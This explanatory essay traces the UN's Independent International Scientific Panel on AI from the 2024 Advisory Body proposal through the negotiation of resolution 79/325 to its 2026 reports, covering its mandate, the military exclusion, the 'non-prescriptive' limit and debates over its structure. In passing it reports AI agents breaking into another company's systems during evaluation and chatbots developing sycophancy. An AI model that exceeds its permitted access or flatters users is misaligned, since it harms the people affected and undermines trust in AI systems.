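# The UN scientific panel on AI: from the 2024 proposal to the Independent International Scientific Panel

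## How a recommendation became a working panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a group of 40 experts who assess, for the member states of the United Nations, what existing research shows about the opportunities, risks and impacts of artificial intelligence. The UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, created the Panel on 26 August 2025. Its members first met in March 2026, and by the end of November they had published a preliminary report and two thematic briefs, which are shorter papers on one subject. They do not set rules or enforce standards. The UN's *FAQ* on the Panel calls it "the first global scientific body dedicated entirely to artificial intelligence". The word "global" distinguishes it from an earlier expert assessment of AI, backed since 2023 by a group of governments led by the United Kingdom.

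In September 2024 an advisory group to the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, recommended a scientific panel on AI and outlined how it might work. Governments agreed to the idea within days but took eleven months to settle the terms, which differ from the group's outline in several ways.

### The Advisory Body and its reasons

Guterres's office suggested an expert group on AI in 2020, in a plan for digital cooperation, but the Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (the Advisory Body) was not formed until October 2023. It had 39 members from 33 countries, chosen from more than 2,000 nominations, according to its press release, *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024). Members served in a personal capacity rather than as representatives of their employers or governments. Their consultations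 drew more than 2,000 participants and over 250 written submissions, and they published an interim report in December 2023.

The final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), makes seven recommendations, the first of which is the scientific panel. The others include a regular policy dialogue among governments, a fund to help poorer countries use AI, and a small AI office inside the UN Secretariat. The members presented the recommendations as a majority consensus, so nobody had to endorse every point.

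The Advisory Body wanted an impartial panel mostly to narrow the information gap between large AI companies and everyone else. AI research produces more material than policymakers can sort through, and much of it is hype. The Advisory Body thought this confusion benefited the companies at the expense of governments, civil society and the public. The companies run the expensive laboratories, so they know things about their systems that nobody else does. The high cost of computing power has also moved fundamental research from universities to private firms, where financial interests may steer it.

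The dispute over "open" AI, which the report covers in a long box, illustrates how hard it can be for governments to assess companies' claims. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run the model. Others keep the model on their own servers and sell access. Companies that withhold details of their systems often cite safety, but secrecy also benefits them commercially, and a ministry without its own specialists cannot easily judge how far to believe the stated reason. The Advisory Body suggested that the scientific panel coordinate work on a graded definition of openness, so that people debating the issue would at least share terms.

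Besides the gap between companies and governments, the members worried that scientists in different countries exchanged too little research. When researchers seldom compare results across borders, their governments can form mistaken ideas of what the other side is doing and grow mistrustful. The members argued that the UN could serve as a "safe harbour" where scientists from countries or companies that would not otherwise deal with each other could discuss the state of the art. Reviewing the research once for all countries would also take less work than having dozens of governments each do it separately.

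A panel of this kind would help a government that has few AI experts of its own a lot by collecting research and explaining it plainly, but it would do much less about facts that companies never publish. The Advisory Body called for more information sharing between AI companies and the wider research community, but an expert panel has no power to make a company share anything.

There was also a political argument for a UN panel, which could draw experts from countries that other AI initiatives had left out. The Advisory Body counted which countries had joined seven international AI initiatives outside the UN, including the principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries. Seven countries had joined all of them, while 118 had joined none, 92 of those in Africa or the Asia-Pacific region. The first figure partly reflects the choice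 of initiatives. One was a statement by the G7 group of large industrial democracies, so only the G7's seven members could have joined every initiative, and all of them had. The second figure is better evidence. The Advisory Body noted that some of the initiatives grew out of ad hoc invitations among like-minded countries, which helps explain who was missing.

### Models, and a warning about copying them

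The Advisory Body named several bodies that already do similar work in other fields: the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation, the Scientific Committee on Antarctic Research, and the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES).

It also named the best known of them, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies set up in 1988. Its members are governments, but scientists write its assessments of published climate research, without pay from the IPCC. Government delegates then approve the summaries for policymakers line by line.

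The Advisory Body admired how systematically these institutions handle large, complicated subjects, but judged that none was "perfectly suited to assessing AI technology". It warned against replicating any of them directly and asked for a tailored design. That caution is easy to forget because journalists and diplomats so often use the phrase "an IPCC for AI".

The International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report) was much closer to the subject. It is an expert assessment of general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task. The United Kingdom commissioned it at the AI summit it hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has chaired it from the start. An interim edition was already out when the Advisory Body finished its work. The Advisory Body recommended that the future panel partner with such efforts and build on them.

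### From advice to a decision of the Assembly

Three days after the Advisory Body released its final report, the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation, as an annex to a wider declaration called the Pact for the Future. The final report came too late to shape the Compact, which governments had been negotiating for months, but the Advisory Body's interim report was already public. The two parallel processes produced similar proposals for a scientific panel.

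In paragraph 56 of the Compact, states committed to setting up a "multidisciplinary Independent International Scientific Panel on AI with balanced geographic representation" within the UN. The panel would promote scientific understanding through assessments of impact, risk and opportunity, drawing on existing initiatives and research networks. The paragraph did not specify the number of members, how they would be chosen or a budget. The UN's telecommunications agency reproduces the text on a page titled *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*.

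The same paragraph commits states to a second institution, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society meet at the UN once a year, for up to two days, to discuss how to govern AI and share what they have tried. The Dialogue has no power to regulate. The Panel presents its annual report there. The Advisory Body, which had proposed holding the Dialogue twice a year, compared its link to the Panel with the link between the UN's climate conferences and the IPCC.

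After the commitment in the Compact, the Assembly still had to write the Panel's terms. The Advisory Body had only advised the Secretary-General, who could act on its report, pass it on or ignore it, and no government had to respond. A General Assembly resolution, by contrast, is an act of the member states. It usually cannot bind them in what they do at home, but it does bind the UN's own bodies, and the Secretary-General has to carry it out. In resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Assembly created the Panel, told the Secretary-General to find candidates and kept the power to appoint them. The Assembly can also change the terms or let them lapse.

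This standing made the resolution harder to draft than the recommendation. The recommendation needed the support of a majority of 39 experts, but the resolution needed wording that 193 governments could accept, since they hoped to adopt it without a vote.

The President of the General Assembly gave the job of finding that wording to the UN ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain, as Digital Watch's *Co-facilitators appointed to lead GDC-related process on defining AI Scientific Panel* reported. Co-facilitators, as diplomats call people in this role, listen to all sides, write the drafts and revise them until no objections remain. They consulted governments on 17 January and 19 February 2025 and other interested groups on 18 February. They then issued an elements paper, *Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2025), which set out the main ideas they had heard but did not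 yet propose legal language. The first full text, the "zero draft", came in March, and five revisions (rev1 to rev5) followed.

One of the most contentious issues in the talks concerned the Global Dialogue rather than the Panel. *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, by CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, traces how the drafts became less ambitious. The third revision included a General Assembly resolution on AI governance as a later outcome of the process. The fourth replaced this with a negotiated declaration. Under the final text, the co-chairs of the second Global Dialogue hold consultations to agree on "common understandings", which feed into a review of the Compact in 2027. Governments seem to have been more willing to hear from scientists than to commit to a negotiated outcome.

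### The sequence of events

- 19 September 2024: the Advisory Body releases *Governing AI for Humanity*.
- 22 September 2024: the General Assembly adopts the Global Digital Compact.
- 28 February 2025: the co-facilitators issue their elements paper.
- 19 March 2025: they publish the zero draft. CADE dates the first four revisions to 15 May, 4 June, 24 June and 17 July; a fifth follows before adoption.
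- 26 August 2025: the Assembly adopts resolution 79/325 without a vote, as the UN General Assembly's library record confirms.
- 25 September 2025: the UN formally launches the Global Dialogue in New York and, on the same day, opens a public call for Panel candidates that runs until 31 October.
- 12 February 2026: the Assembly appoints the 40 members, this time by a recorded vote at the request of the United States, according to the UN's information centre for Western Europe in *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Guterres had announced his list on 4 February.
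- 3 March 2026: the Panel holds its first meeting and elects two co-chairs, Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate.
- 1 July 2026: the Panel releases its preliminary report, as the Chinese news agency Xinhua noted in *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The first Global Dialogue follows in Geneva on 6 and 7 July.
- 21 September 2026: the Panel releases its first thematic brief, announced under the heading *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), about AI agents that broke into another company's systems while OpenAI was evaluating them.
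- 16 October 2026: the President of the General Assembly appoints the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of the Republic of Korea to chair the second Global Dialogue.
- 20 November 2026: the UN Innovation Network lists the second brief, on how countries can build AI capacity, in its library as *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. Xinhua reported the publication two days later, in *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026).

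The General Assembly created the Panel in August 2025 without a vote. Less than six months later, in February 2026, a state insisted on a vote on the appointment of its members. The adoption without a vote is weak evidence of enthusiasm for the Panel, because it shows only that no state insisted on one.

The second brief came out just before an AI safety summit that Barbados and the UN co-hosted in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. There Guterres asked member states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). That would put the deadline in November 2027, shortly after the Assembly is due to review what it has already set up.

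The second Global Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and the high-level review of the Compact will follow in September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). At that review, the Assembly may decide whether the Panel's terms of reference continue. UN officials describe the Panel as a "standing" mechanism, unlike the temporary Advisory Body, and its members' first terms run until 11 February 2029, as the International Institute for Sustainable Development noted in *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. The review will fall about halfway through those terms.

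## What the panel may study and what it may say

The Advisory Body gave its proposed panel a long list of jobs, but in resolution 79/325 the General Assembly gave the Panel one main job, to assess existing research. Although the Panel may not study military AI, the shorter list has ruled out very few other topics so far. The limit on what the Panel may say has been harder to apply.

### Two lists of tasks

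In its first recommendation, the Advisory Body asked for an annual survey of AI's "capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties". The survey would identify where scientists agree on the technology's direction and where they need to do more research. The panel would also study how AI could serve the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030, in fields such as health care, farming and finance. And it would report on emerging issues, including "significant gaps in the governance landscape".

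The UN General Assembly asked the Panel for assessments that bring together and analyse what researchers have already found about AI's opportunities, risks and impacts.

| Subject | Recommended panel | Resolution 79/325 |
|---|---|---|
| What to assess | Capabilities, opportunities, risks, uncertainties | Opportunities, risks, impacts |
| Scientific consensus and research needs | Identify both | No mention |
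| Gaps in governance | Report on significant ones | No mention |
| Research of its own | Not necessarily | Synthesis and analysis of existing research |
| Technical standards | Take part in a standards exchange | No exchange |
| Capacity-building | Inform a new network of training centres | Inform UN efforts in general |
| Open and closed AI | Coordinate a process on degrees of openness | A topic for the Global Dialogue |
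| Military AI | No exclusion | Excluded |
| Policy advice | No stated limit | "Policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" |

Organisations that write technical standards for AI use terms such as fairness, safety and transparency without agreed definitions. The Advisory Body therefore proposed a standards exchange, in which these organisations would meet with companies, civil society and members of the scientific panel, and keep a shared register of definitions and of standards for measuring AI systems. The resolution does not include this exchange.

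The Advisory Body had wanted scientists to sort out the question of openness first, but the question went to the Global Dialogue, whose agenda for governments and other stakeholders includes open-source software, open data and open models. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) nevertheless sorts models into four degrees of openness, from proprietary models to fully open development, and compares how much control each leaves to outsiders and how well the developer can prevent misuse. The Advisory Body wanted a graded scheme of this kind, though the Panel's takes up only one table.

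### How "capabilities" and early warning left the text

The United Nations' elements paper of 28 February 2025 still proposed a broad mandate for the Panel. The Panel would assess AI's capabilities, opportunities, impacts and risks. It would also carry out horizon scanning, a systematic search for developments still some way off, and give early warnings about fast-moving technologies. It could also start targeted research on gaps in capacity-building.

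Horizon scanning and early warning disappeared first. Neither is in the zero draft of 19 March, which *CCIA Comments on the Zero Draft* reproduces with edits proposed by CCIA, a trade association of internet and telecommunications companies. The marked-up copy still has "capabilities", and its closest phrase to an early warning is "timely and adaptive outputs". The second revision, of 4 June, has neither, and its mandate is almost in its final wording, including the phrase "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". In the third revision, three weeks later, the co-facilitators added "evidence-based" to the clause and put capacity-building back in a separate paragraph.

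The drafts do not include reasons for the cuts. The most likely explanation is that the Global Digital Compact mentions only impact, risk and opportunity, and diplomats who want to avoid a vote tend to reuse agreed language. Overlap with the Safety Report may also have played a part, since capabilities are one of its main subjects (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, abstract).

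Losing the word has made little difference in practice. On its website, the Panel presents its *Preliminary Report* as an assessment of AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks. The evidence chapter opens with test scores, including a rise in the best result on FrontierMath, a benchmark of mathematical reasoning, from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The report also discusses future trajectories, extending as far as self-improving agents. The September 2026 brief on the break-in by AI agents served as an early warning, whether or not the resolution uses the term. Governance gaps also came back in practice. One of the Panel's seven working groups covers governance, and the report describes the rules in different regions as fragmented.

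A government could still object that the Panel is exceeding its mandate. At the Panel's first briefing to the General Assembly, on 19 June 2026, India called for "strict adherence to the agreed mandate, scope, and modalities", according to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), an automatic record of the session. The Panel would have a good reply if the objection were to its work on capabilities, because nobody can assess a technology's risks without first establishing what it can do. Other delegations wanted more of this work. Uganda called the Panel a global early warning system, and France told the Panel's members not to be afraid of sounding the alarm.

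The words "existing research" constrain the panel more tightly, because a panel that reviews the literature has to wait for studies to be published. Bengio told the delegates that studies of AI's effects take months or years to carry out and publish, while companies deploy the technology without waiting for them.

The Panel's reliance on existing research also limits which countries its evidence covers. It found that US workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had seen relative employment declines of roughly 15%, while Danish data showed effects near zero. Both countries are rich, and the Panel warned that policy built on such evidence may not hold where two thirds of the world's workers live. Under the elements paper, the Panel could have started a study of at least some of what is missing, but the resolution gives it the task of assessing research that others have done.

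### The military exclusion

The Advisory Body did not exclude military AI from the panel's work. It wrote in its report that autonomous weapons raise serious legal, security and humanitarian questions, and it listed the use of AI in armed conflict among the regional priorities that major initiatives had neglected. It wanted the proposed AI office to focus on "civilian applications of AI". Since that office would have supported the panel, its focus might have led the panel to favour civilian subjects, though nothing in the recommendation itself required that.

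The military exclusion became broader during the negotiations. CCIA's copy of the zero draft has no military clause. In the second revision, the phrase "non-military domain" described the Compact in which states had made their commitments. In the third revision, it described the new resolution, which "does not touch the development or use of artificial intelligence for military purposes". By adoption, the co-facilitators had extended it to the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue, which "are limited to the non-military domain".

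This sentence is in the preamble, where the Assembly gives context, rather than in the numbered paragraphs that contain its instructions. The Panel still treats it as binding. After Russia insisted in June that the work stay purely non-military, Bengio replied that avoiding military applications was clearly part of the mandate.

The wording excludes AI "for military purposes", but many AI systems have no single purpose, and a model that finds flaws in software can help whoever runs it. The Panel's preliminary report discusses this problem in a long box. In tests in the spring of 2026, new models found many previously unknown flaws in widely used software. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let a remote attacker crash a machine with two malformed packets. With the help of AI models, Firefox developers fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026,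 up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Attackers could use similar models to look for flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

The Panel dealt with this by discussing the capability but only some of its users. The preliminary report covers criminals, "private actors" and threats to critical infrastructure. Bengio likewise spoke of criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors when he explained to the Assembly why the Panel could cover cyberattacks. This approach is workable, but governments run some of the most capable hacking operations in the world, so an account of AI and cyberattacks that omits military use probably understates the danger.

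The Panel may still study other state uses of AI. It discusses mass surveillance in connection with the right to privacy, and it mentions national security as a reason countries want computing power within their own borders.

### The meaning of "non-prescriptive"

The Assembly did not define "non-prescriptive". The IPCC describes its own reports in nearly identical terms, as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", and the Panel has adopted that wording.

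The Panel may inform a choice but may not recommend one. It can report how often a safeguard fails in tests. It can also conclude that one measure reduces a risk more than another, or estimate what will happen if governments do nothing. These are claims about cause and effect, which evidence can support or refute. Which measure governments should adopt also depends on how much they value safety against growth, cost or national control, and research cannot settle that.

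Bengio gave much the same account in June. According to UN Transcripts, he told the Assembly that the Panel does not produce recommendations, and that countries would bring their own values and preferences to the Global Dialogue. If the Panel did that work for them, he said, it would be "very quickly politicized" and would struggle to stick to the evidence. His co-chair, Ressa, was less strict. She told delegates that policy was their job, then added, "So we recommend, but you must create and implement policies". She was answering live, so her wording is weak evidence that the two disagree, but it does show how easily findings and recommendations can be confused.

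The UN panel may not make recommendations. The Safety Report also makes no specific policy recommendations, as the Australian Department of Industry notes on its page about the 2026 edition.

Choosing what is "policy-relevant" also takes judgement. Bengio explained that the members picked the points that matter for coming decisions from a large scientific literature. A panel that makes no recommendations can still influence policy through what it includes in its summary and what it leaves out.

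### Warnings that come close to advice

The Panel's central warning in July 2026 was that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The mandate allows this warning because it is a finding about the world. It assumes some standard of adequate protection, but so does a finding that a bridge is unsafe. At the launch, Secretary-General Guterres, rather than the Panel, made the call to act. "My message to governments is simple: do not wait," he said (UN News, 2026). He can urge governments to act without breaching the Panel's terms.

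The report mixes conditional statements about policy with firmer ones. The Panel wrote, for example, that coordinated international action on shared standards "could mitigate risks" and that open models "can make it easier" to adapt AI to a region. But it also wrote that AI agents are "a step change that demands action", that governance should address the economics of disinformation as well as content moderation, and that "legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems". It argued that banning all access to generative AI for minors would conflict with beneficial uses in education and health care, and suggested that a global AI fund, which Guterres had proposed, may help poorer countries.

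Some of these lines would need only light editing to comply with a strict reading of the rule. A sentence about what governments need could instead say what will probably happen without it. The sentence on legal incentives is harder to fix, because governments disagree about whether to make AI safer through law, voluntary commitments or the market, and the sentence favours one of these. The remark about the fund is mildly worded, but it supports a particular proposal by the head of the organisation to which the Panel belongs. On a strict reading, then, the Panel has already broken the rule in places. But it has not drawn up a list of recommendations or told states to adopt a particular treaty or law, and it seems to follow this looser standard.

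Many developing countries would like the Panel to make recommendations. In June, Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, asked whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations". The group also asked what the Panel would recommend on access to technology and infrastructure, and how it would approach financing, technology transfer and intellectual property barriers. China separately asked for actionable recommendations, and the Philippines asked for specific ones.

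India, a member of the same group, aligned itself with the group's statement but then warned against turning the Panel into a forum for "political negotiation or policy prescription". Switzerland, which is outside the group, also said that drafting political recommendations was not the Panel's role.

The request has merit, since a ministry without specialists may get little from a neutral list of findings. But rich and poor countries have negotiated against each other for decades over the subjects the group named, especially technology transfer and intellectual property. If the Panel recommended terms, it would be taking a side, and the other side would have good reason to question its science.

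The Panel responded in its preliminary report by listing things countries can do about the AI divide, such as programmes to retain talent, computing credits for local developers and national AI safety institutes. It did not rank them by cost or likely effect. Ranking them would help a small ministry considerably, and the mandate would allow it wherever the evidence is good enough, because the Panel can compare the effects of policies without recommending any of them.

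The European Union's delegate accepted that the Panel does not prescribe policy and asked how it would convey an urgent need for government action without overstepping. The United Kingdom asked almost the same question. Bengio at first said only that the members had kept this limit in mind throughout their work. He later added that governments will often have to decide before strong evidence exists, and that they can borrow from risk management, where the size of the stakes guides the decision. The Panel's role is to describe those stakes.

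The Panel can state how bad an outcome might be, how uncertain the estimate is, whether anyone could reverse the damage and how long governments have before they lose an option. Readers can then draw the conclusion without the Panel stating it. But consensus tends to soften such statements. Ressa told the Assembly that the members had built "toward the center" to reach agreement, and that their findings were therefore "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". By her account, governments would be misreading the report if they took it as a full measure of the danger.

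### The dispute over the definition of AI

Two weeks after the preliminary report came out, the writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) argued in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the Panel, in trying to sound neutral, had made a political choice in its definition of AI.

The Panel defines AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". They infer from inputs how to generate outputs, with varying degrees of autonomy, and modern ones "learn from experience represented by data". Salvaggio compared this with earlier official definitions. The OECD's 2019 definition referred to "human-defined objectives" and described AI systems as designed to operate with some autonomy. The OECD dropped both phrases in 2023. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 restored the reference to design, but not the one to human-defined objectives. The Panel's definition doesn't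 mention design or objectives of any kind.

Salvaggio argued that a definition without designers makes autonomy look like a natural property of machines, when companies decide to build it, and that calling data "experience" makes software sound like a person. Governments will use the UN's report as a reference, he argued, so their policies could repeat the omission. He attributed the wording partly to Bengio's concern with existential risk, which Salvaggio thought directs attention to what AI systems can do and away from the people who build them.

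He is right about the definition, which mentions no developer, owner or user. The contrast is sharper in the next paragraph, where the Panel describes narrow, task-specific systems as "designed" for their tasks but defines general-purpose ones by what they can do. Some later passages have the same slant. For instance, the Panel writes that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", a habit of flattering users, to prolong conversations. That sentence doesn't mention the companies that train the chatbots and choose what to reward.

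The title of his article goes too far, though, because the rest of the preliminary report often discusses developers. The Panel points out that companies largely design the safety tests for their own products, so that assurance "largely depends on developer goodwill". It notes that decisions about training data, safeguards and release "sit inside private firms", and it describes AI persuasion as "engineered, not inevitable". Salvaggio himself quotes a line in which the Panel names design and deployment decisions as the main drivers of harm. He sees this line as a sensible exception that the definition undermines, but the report has so many similar passages that the point is closer to a theme.

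The word "experience" may also be meant in its technical sense, since machine-learning textbooks have long used it for the data from which a program improves. Forty experts from many fields had to accept the definition, so it is weak evidence of one co-chair's outlook. A definition of AI systems also does not have to settle who is responsible for them. The EU's definition does not name developers either, but the AI Act still requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents.

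The more serious worry is that people will copy the definition without the rest of the report. A ministry drafting its first AI law may well lift two sentences and ignore the chapter on market concentration. It could then miss the role of companies, which the definition omits. The Panel could easily fix this by adding that companies build and train these systems and set their objectives. This would not breach the mandate, because it is a fact and not a recommendation. The Assembly has not fixed a definition of AI for the Panel, so the Panel is free to write a new one for its first full annual report in 2027.

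## Size, term and the place of governments

No government approves the Panel's reports, so its members can rewrite their definition of AI without asking one. Developing countries had wanted governments to be more closely involved, through a body of state representatives sitting alongside the scientists. In the spring of 2025 the co-facilitators tried two versions of a two-part structure before settling on a single group of 40 experts, which the General Assembly created that August.

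### From a steering committee to two committees

The 39-member UN High-level Advisory Body on AI had suggested that the panel start with 30 to 50 members. They would meet mostly online and perhaps twice a year in person, in cities that host UN offices, including some in developing countries. Subject working groups could include additional people. A steering committee would set the research agenda, oversee spending, build ties with universities and review the panel's output.

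The Advisory Body did not specify who would sit on the steering committee, which was a significant gap because whoever writes the research agenda largely decides which benefits and harms the panel examines. Under its plan, governments could nominate members but would have had no body of their own and no part in approving reports. The co-facilitators' elements paper of February 2025 was vaguer still, calling for independent experts without giving a number.

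Two weeks later, on 14 March, Iraq proposed a much larger role for states in a statement for the Group of 77 (2025), the negotiating bloc of 134 developing countries. Government representatives would form a plenary, governments would elect a small leadership group called a bureau, and independent scientists would staff the working groups. The bloc wanted "a balance between political legitimacy and scientific credibility", which it argued required defined roles for both states and scientists.

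The co-facilitators published the zero draft five days later. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) reproduces it clause by clause with comments. The Panel would have two tiers, as the developing countries wished, but the members of both would serve in a personal capacity rather than represent governments. The Secretary-General would appoint an Expert Committee of 20, and the General Assembly would elect an Advisory Committee of 40.

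The Expert Committee would hold nearly all the power. It would oversee everything the Panel published, choose the research areas, set up working groups and assign members of both committees to them. The Secretary-General would pick its two chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The Advisory Committee would "contribute to" the outputs, but the co-facilitators did not explain how.

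Under the 2024 proposal, the General Assembly would have divided the 40 advisers' seats equally among the UN's five regional groups, eight to each. Eastern Europe's 23 countries would have had as many seats as Africa's 54.

ICC welcomed the Expert Committee as small and agile enough to keep up with the technology. Human rights groups were more worried about the Advisory Committee. In ARTICLE 19's *Written Follow-Up from 2 April 2025 UN Stakeholder Consultation* (2025), seven organisations and three academics and policy researchers complained that it was unclear how much weight the advisers' contribution would carry, and feared that the committee might "mediate or neutralise the substance of the Panel's outputs". They also doubted that good experts would work unpaid for a panel that was not truly independent.

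The fear was reasonable, because governments would have elected the advisers, and diplomats usually campaign for their own country's candidate in General Assembly elections. Developing countries also had little reason to like the draft, because it gave states a vote on the advisers but no seats of their own. Governments discussed the zero draft in five rounds between 1 April and 12 May, according to the schedule on the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* page.

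### A proposal from Oxford

In late April, while those talks were still going on, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) offered a compromise in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*. They suggested replacing the 40 elected advisers with an Advisory Council of 40 elected states. The council would meet three times a year to approve the list of experts, make recommendations on any budget and vote on the annual report. An Expert Committee of 15 to 20 people, with no current ties to industry or government, would write the report. Four working groups of another 15 to 20 experts each would supply the material, for a total of 75 to 100 experts.

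The 2024 proposal modeled its council on technical agencies rather than on climate science. The International Civil Aviation Organization's governing council of 36 states appoints its expert commission, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's board of 35 states approves changes to safety standards. In both bodies, governments take turns on a small board so that 193 delegations need not discuss every technical question.

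The voting rules were the most original part of the proposal. The experts' text would stand unless two thirds of the council voted to change a passage. Any state that disagreed could add a footnote recording its dissent, much as states can attach reservations to treaties. Governments could then object publicly without forcing the scientists to weaken the text.

Under the proposal, an amendment would need 27 votes if all 40 states voted, so a small group of governments could not rewrite the experts' findings. But the council would also have to approve the whole report by a two-thirds majority, so 14 states could block approval. A blocked vote would do limited damage, because the working groups would already have published their own reports as drafts.

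Morse and colleagues also wanted an informal rule that countries leading in AI would always have seats, since their absence would hurt the Panel's credibility. That advice looks harder to follow now than it did in April 2025, because the United States has voted against appointing the Panel's members. A permanent American seat would have given a determined opponent of the Panel a regular vote on the science.

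### The Plenary on AI and its removal

In the first revision, of 15 May, the co-facilitators moved closer to the developing countries' position. They replaced the two committees with a single Panel of 40 members, whom a separate appointment committee would choose. They also proposed a "Plenary on AI", a new subsidiary body of the General Assembly in which governments would meet twice a year. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), the Plenary would discuss the Panel's work, give it input, elect half of the appointment committee and set the date and place of the next Global Dialogue.

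CADE mentions no power to approve or amend the Panel's reports, so the Plenary would have been weaker than both its IPCC counterpart and the council that the Oxford researchers had in mind. It would still have given governments a regular place to tell the scientists what they wanted studied.

The co-facilitators removed the Plenary on AI after 20 days, in the second revision of 4 June, but kept the Panel of 40. Instead, the Panel would update the whole General Assembly once a year and hear delegates' views. The second revision also changed the Panel's leadership, according to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). The first revision had called for two co-chairs and three vice-chairs from the five regional groups, presumably one from each. Under the second, the members would elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country,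 and up to three vice-chairs.

| Design | Experts | What governments would do | Members' term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory Body, September 2024 | 30–50 | Nominate candidates | Rotation within a mandate of 3–5 years |
| Group of 77, March 2025 | No number | Sit in a plenary and elect a bureau | Not specified |
| Zero draft, March 2025 | 20 experts and 40 advisers | Elect the advisers | 3 years, renewable once |
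| Oxford proposal, April 2025 | 75–100, counting working groups | Approve experts and report through a council of 40 states | 2 years, renewable |
| Rev1, May 2025 | 40 | Meet in a Plenary on AI twice a year | 3 years |
| Rev2, June 2025 | 40 | Appoint members, hear one update a year | 3 years |
| Resolution 79/325, August 2025 | 40 | Appoint members, hear up to two updates a year | 3 years |

The panel kept the 40 seats of the zero draft's Advisory Committee, but its members now had the job the draft had given to experts. Forty is in the middle of the range the Advisory Body had recommended, and governments seem to have argued little about it.

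The digital rights organisation Global Partners Digital (GPD) called the second revision a "clear regression" in *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025). It objected to a "more state-centric appointment process" and to less room for non-state groups in the Global Dialogue. But GPD reported that the Group of 77 and China could not support the text either, because they wanted member states to come first in AI governance.

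The two complaints are compatible because they concern different powers. Rights groups objected that governments would have more control over choosing the members, since the Assembly would now appoint them. Developing countries objected to the loss of the plenary, through which governments would have guided the Panel after the appointments. Global Partners Digital had praised the first revision for its appointment committee without mentioning the Plenary on AI, although an intergovernmental body meeting twice a year would have been at least as state-centric as a vote on a list of names.

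Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the Group of 77 and is now a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, gives the fullest public account of the dispute in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He wrote that the developing countries argued for "a tenuous link" through which governments could give the Panel administrative and governance guidance, and for more say over nominations. The countries of the Global North, he wrote, "fervently opposed any channel for potential government influence". Everyone agreed much more readily that the Panel should be independent of large technology companies. Governments also wanted to keep UN agencies at a distance because they compete with one another for money and mandates.

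He was a party to the dispute, so his account of the other side's motives needs some caution. He also describes his own side's position as milder than the record shows. In March 2025 Iraq had requested a plenary of governments with an elected bureau, which is much more than a tenuous link. The bloc may have lowered its demands as the talks went on, or the request may look smaller in hindsight. But the sequence of drafts fits his main point, since the co-facilitators included a government body in one draft and the next revision left it out.

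In the third revision, the co-facilitators made some concessions to developing countries. They raised the number of updates to the Assembly from one a year to as many as two, restored the phrase "balanced geographic representation" from the Global Digital Compact, and added a paragraph on capacity-building. These changes gave governments no role in running the Panel, but they may have made the loss of the plenary easier to accept.

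### What a plenary gives and what it costs

The Group of 77 proposed a structure close to that of the IPCC and IPBES. In both, Oweke explains, governments help choose the questions, and they review drafts and approve the final summaries. A plenary of member states also decides the rules of procedure, which cover conflicts of interest, how reports move from draft to approval, how the body makes decisions and what the experts' roles are. A bureau administers the rules.

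A government that has helped pick the questions and approved the summary will have a sense of ownership and find it harder to dismiss the findings later. Its officials will also already know the report well when it comes out. Scientists benefit too, because when a delegation objects to a finding, they can point to rules that the delegation accepted years earlier.

Government approval slows the IPCC's work. An assessment cycle takes six or seven years, and approval has grown harder as climate change has become more politicised. Approval also makes the IPCC less independent. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) consider line-by-line approval by governments a more serious problem for the IPCC's independence than its funding. They are researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, and Virginia Dignum sat on the Advisory Body that recommended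 the Panel.

For AI, approval by consensus would have been especially awkward. At the February 2026 vote on the members, the United States, home to many of the leading AI companies, called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to UN meetings coverage. American delegates would have been unlikely to approve a summary by the Panel line by line. The Panel's members published a preliminary report less than five months after their appointment, and they could hardly have done so if governments had needed to negotiate its text.

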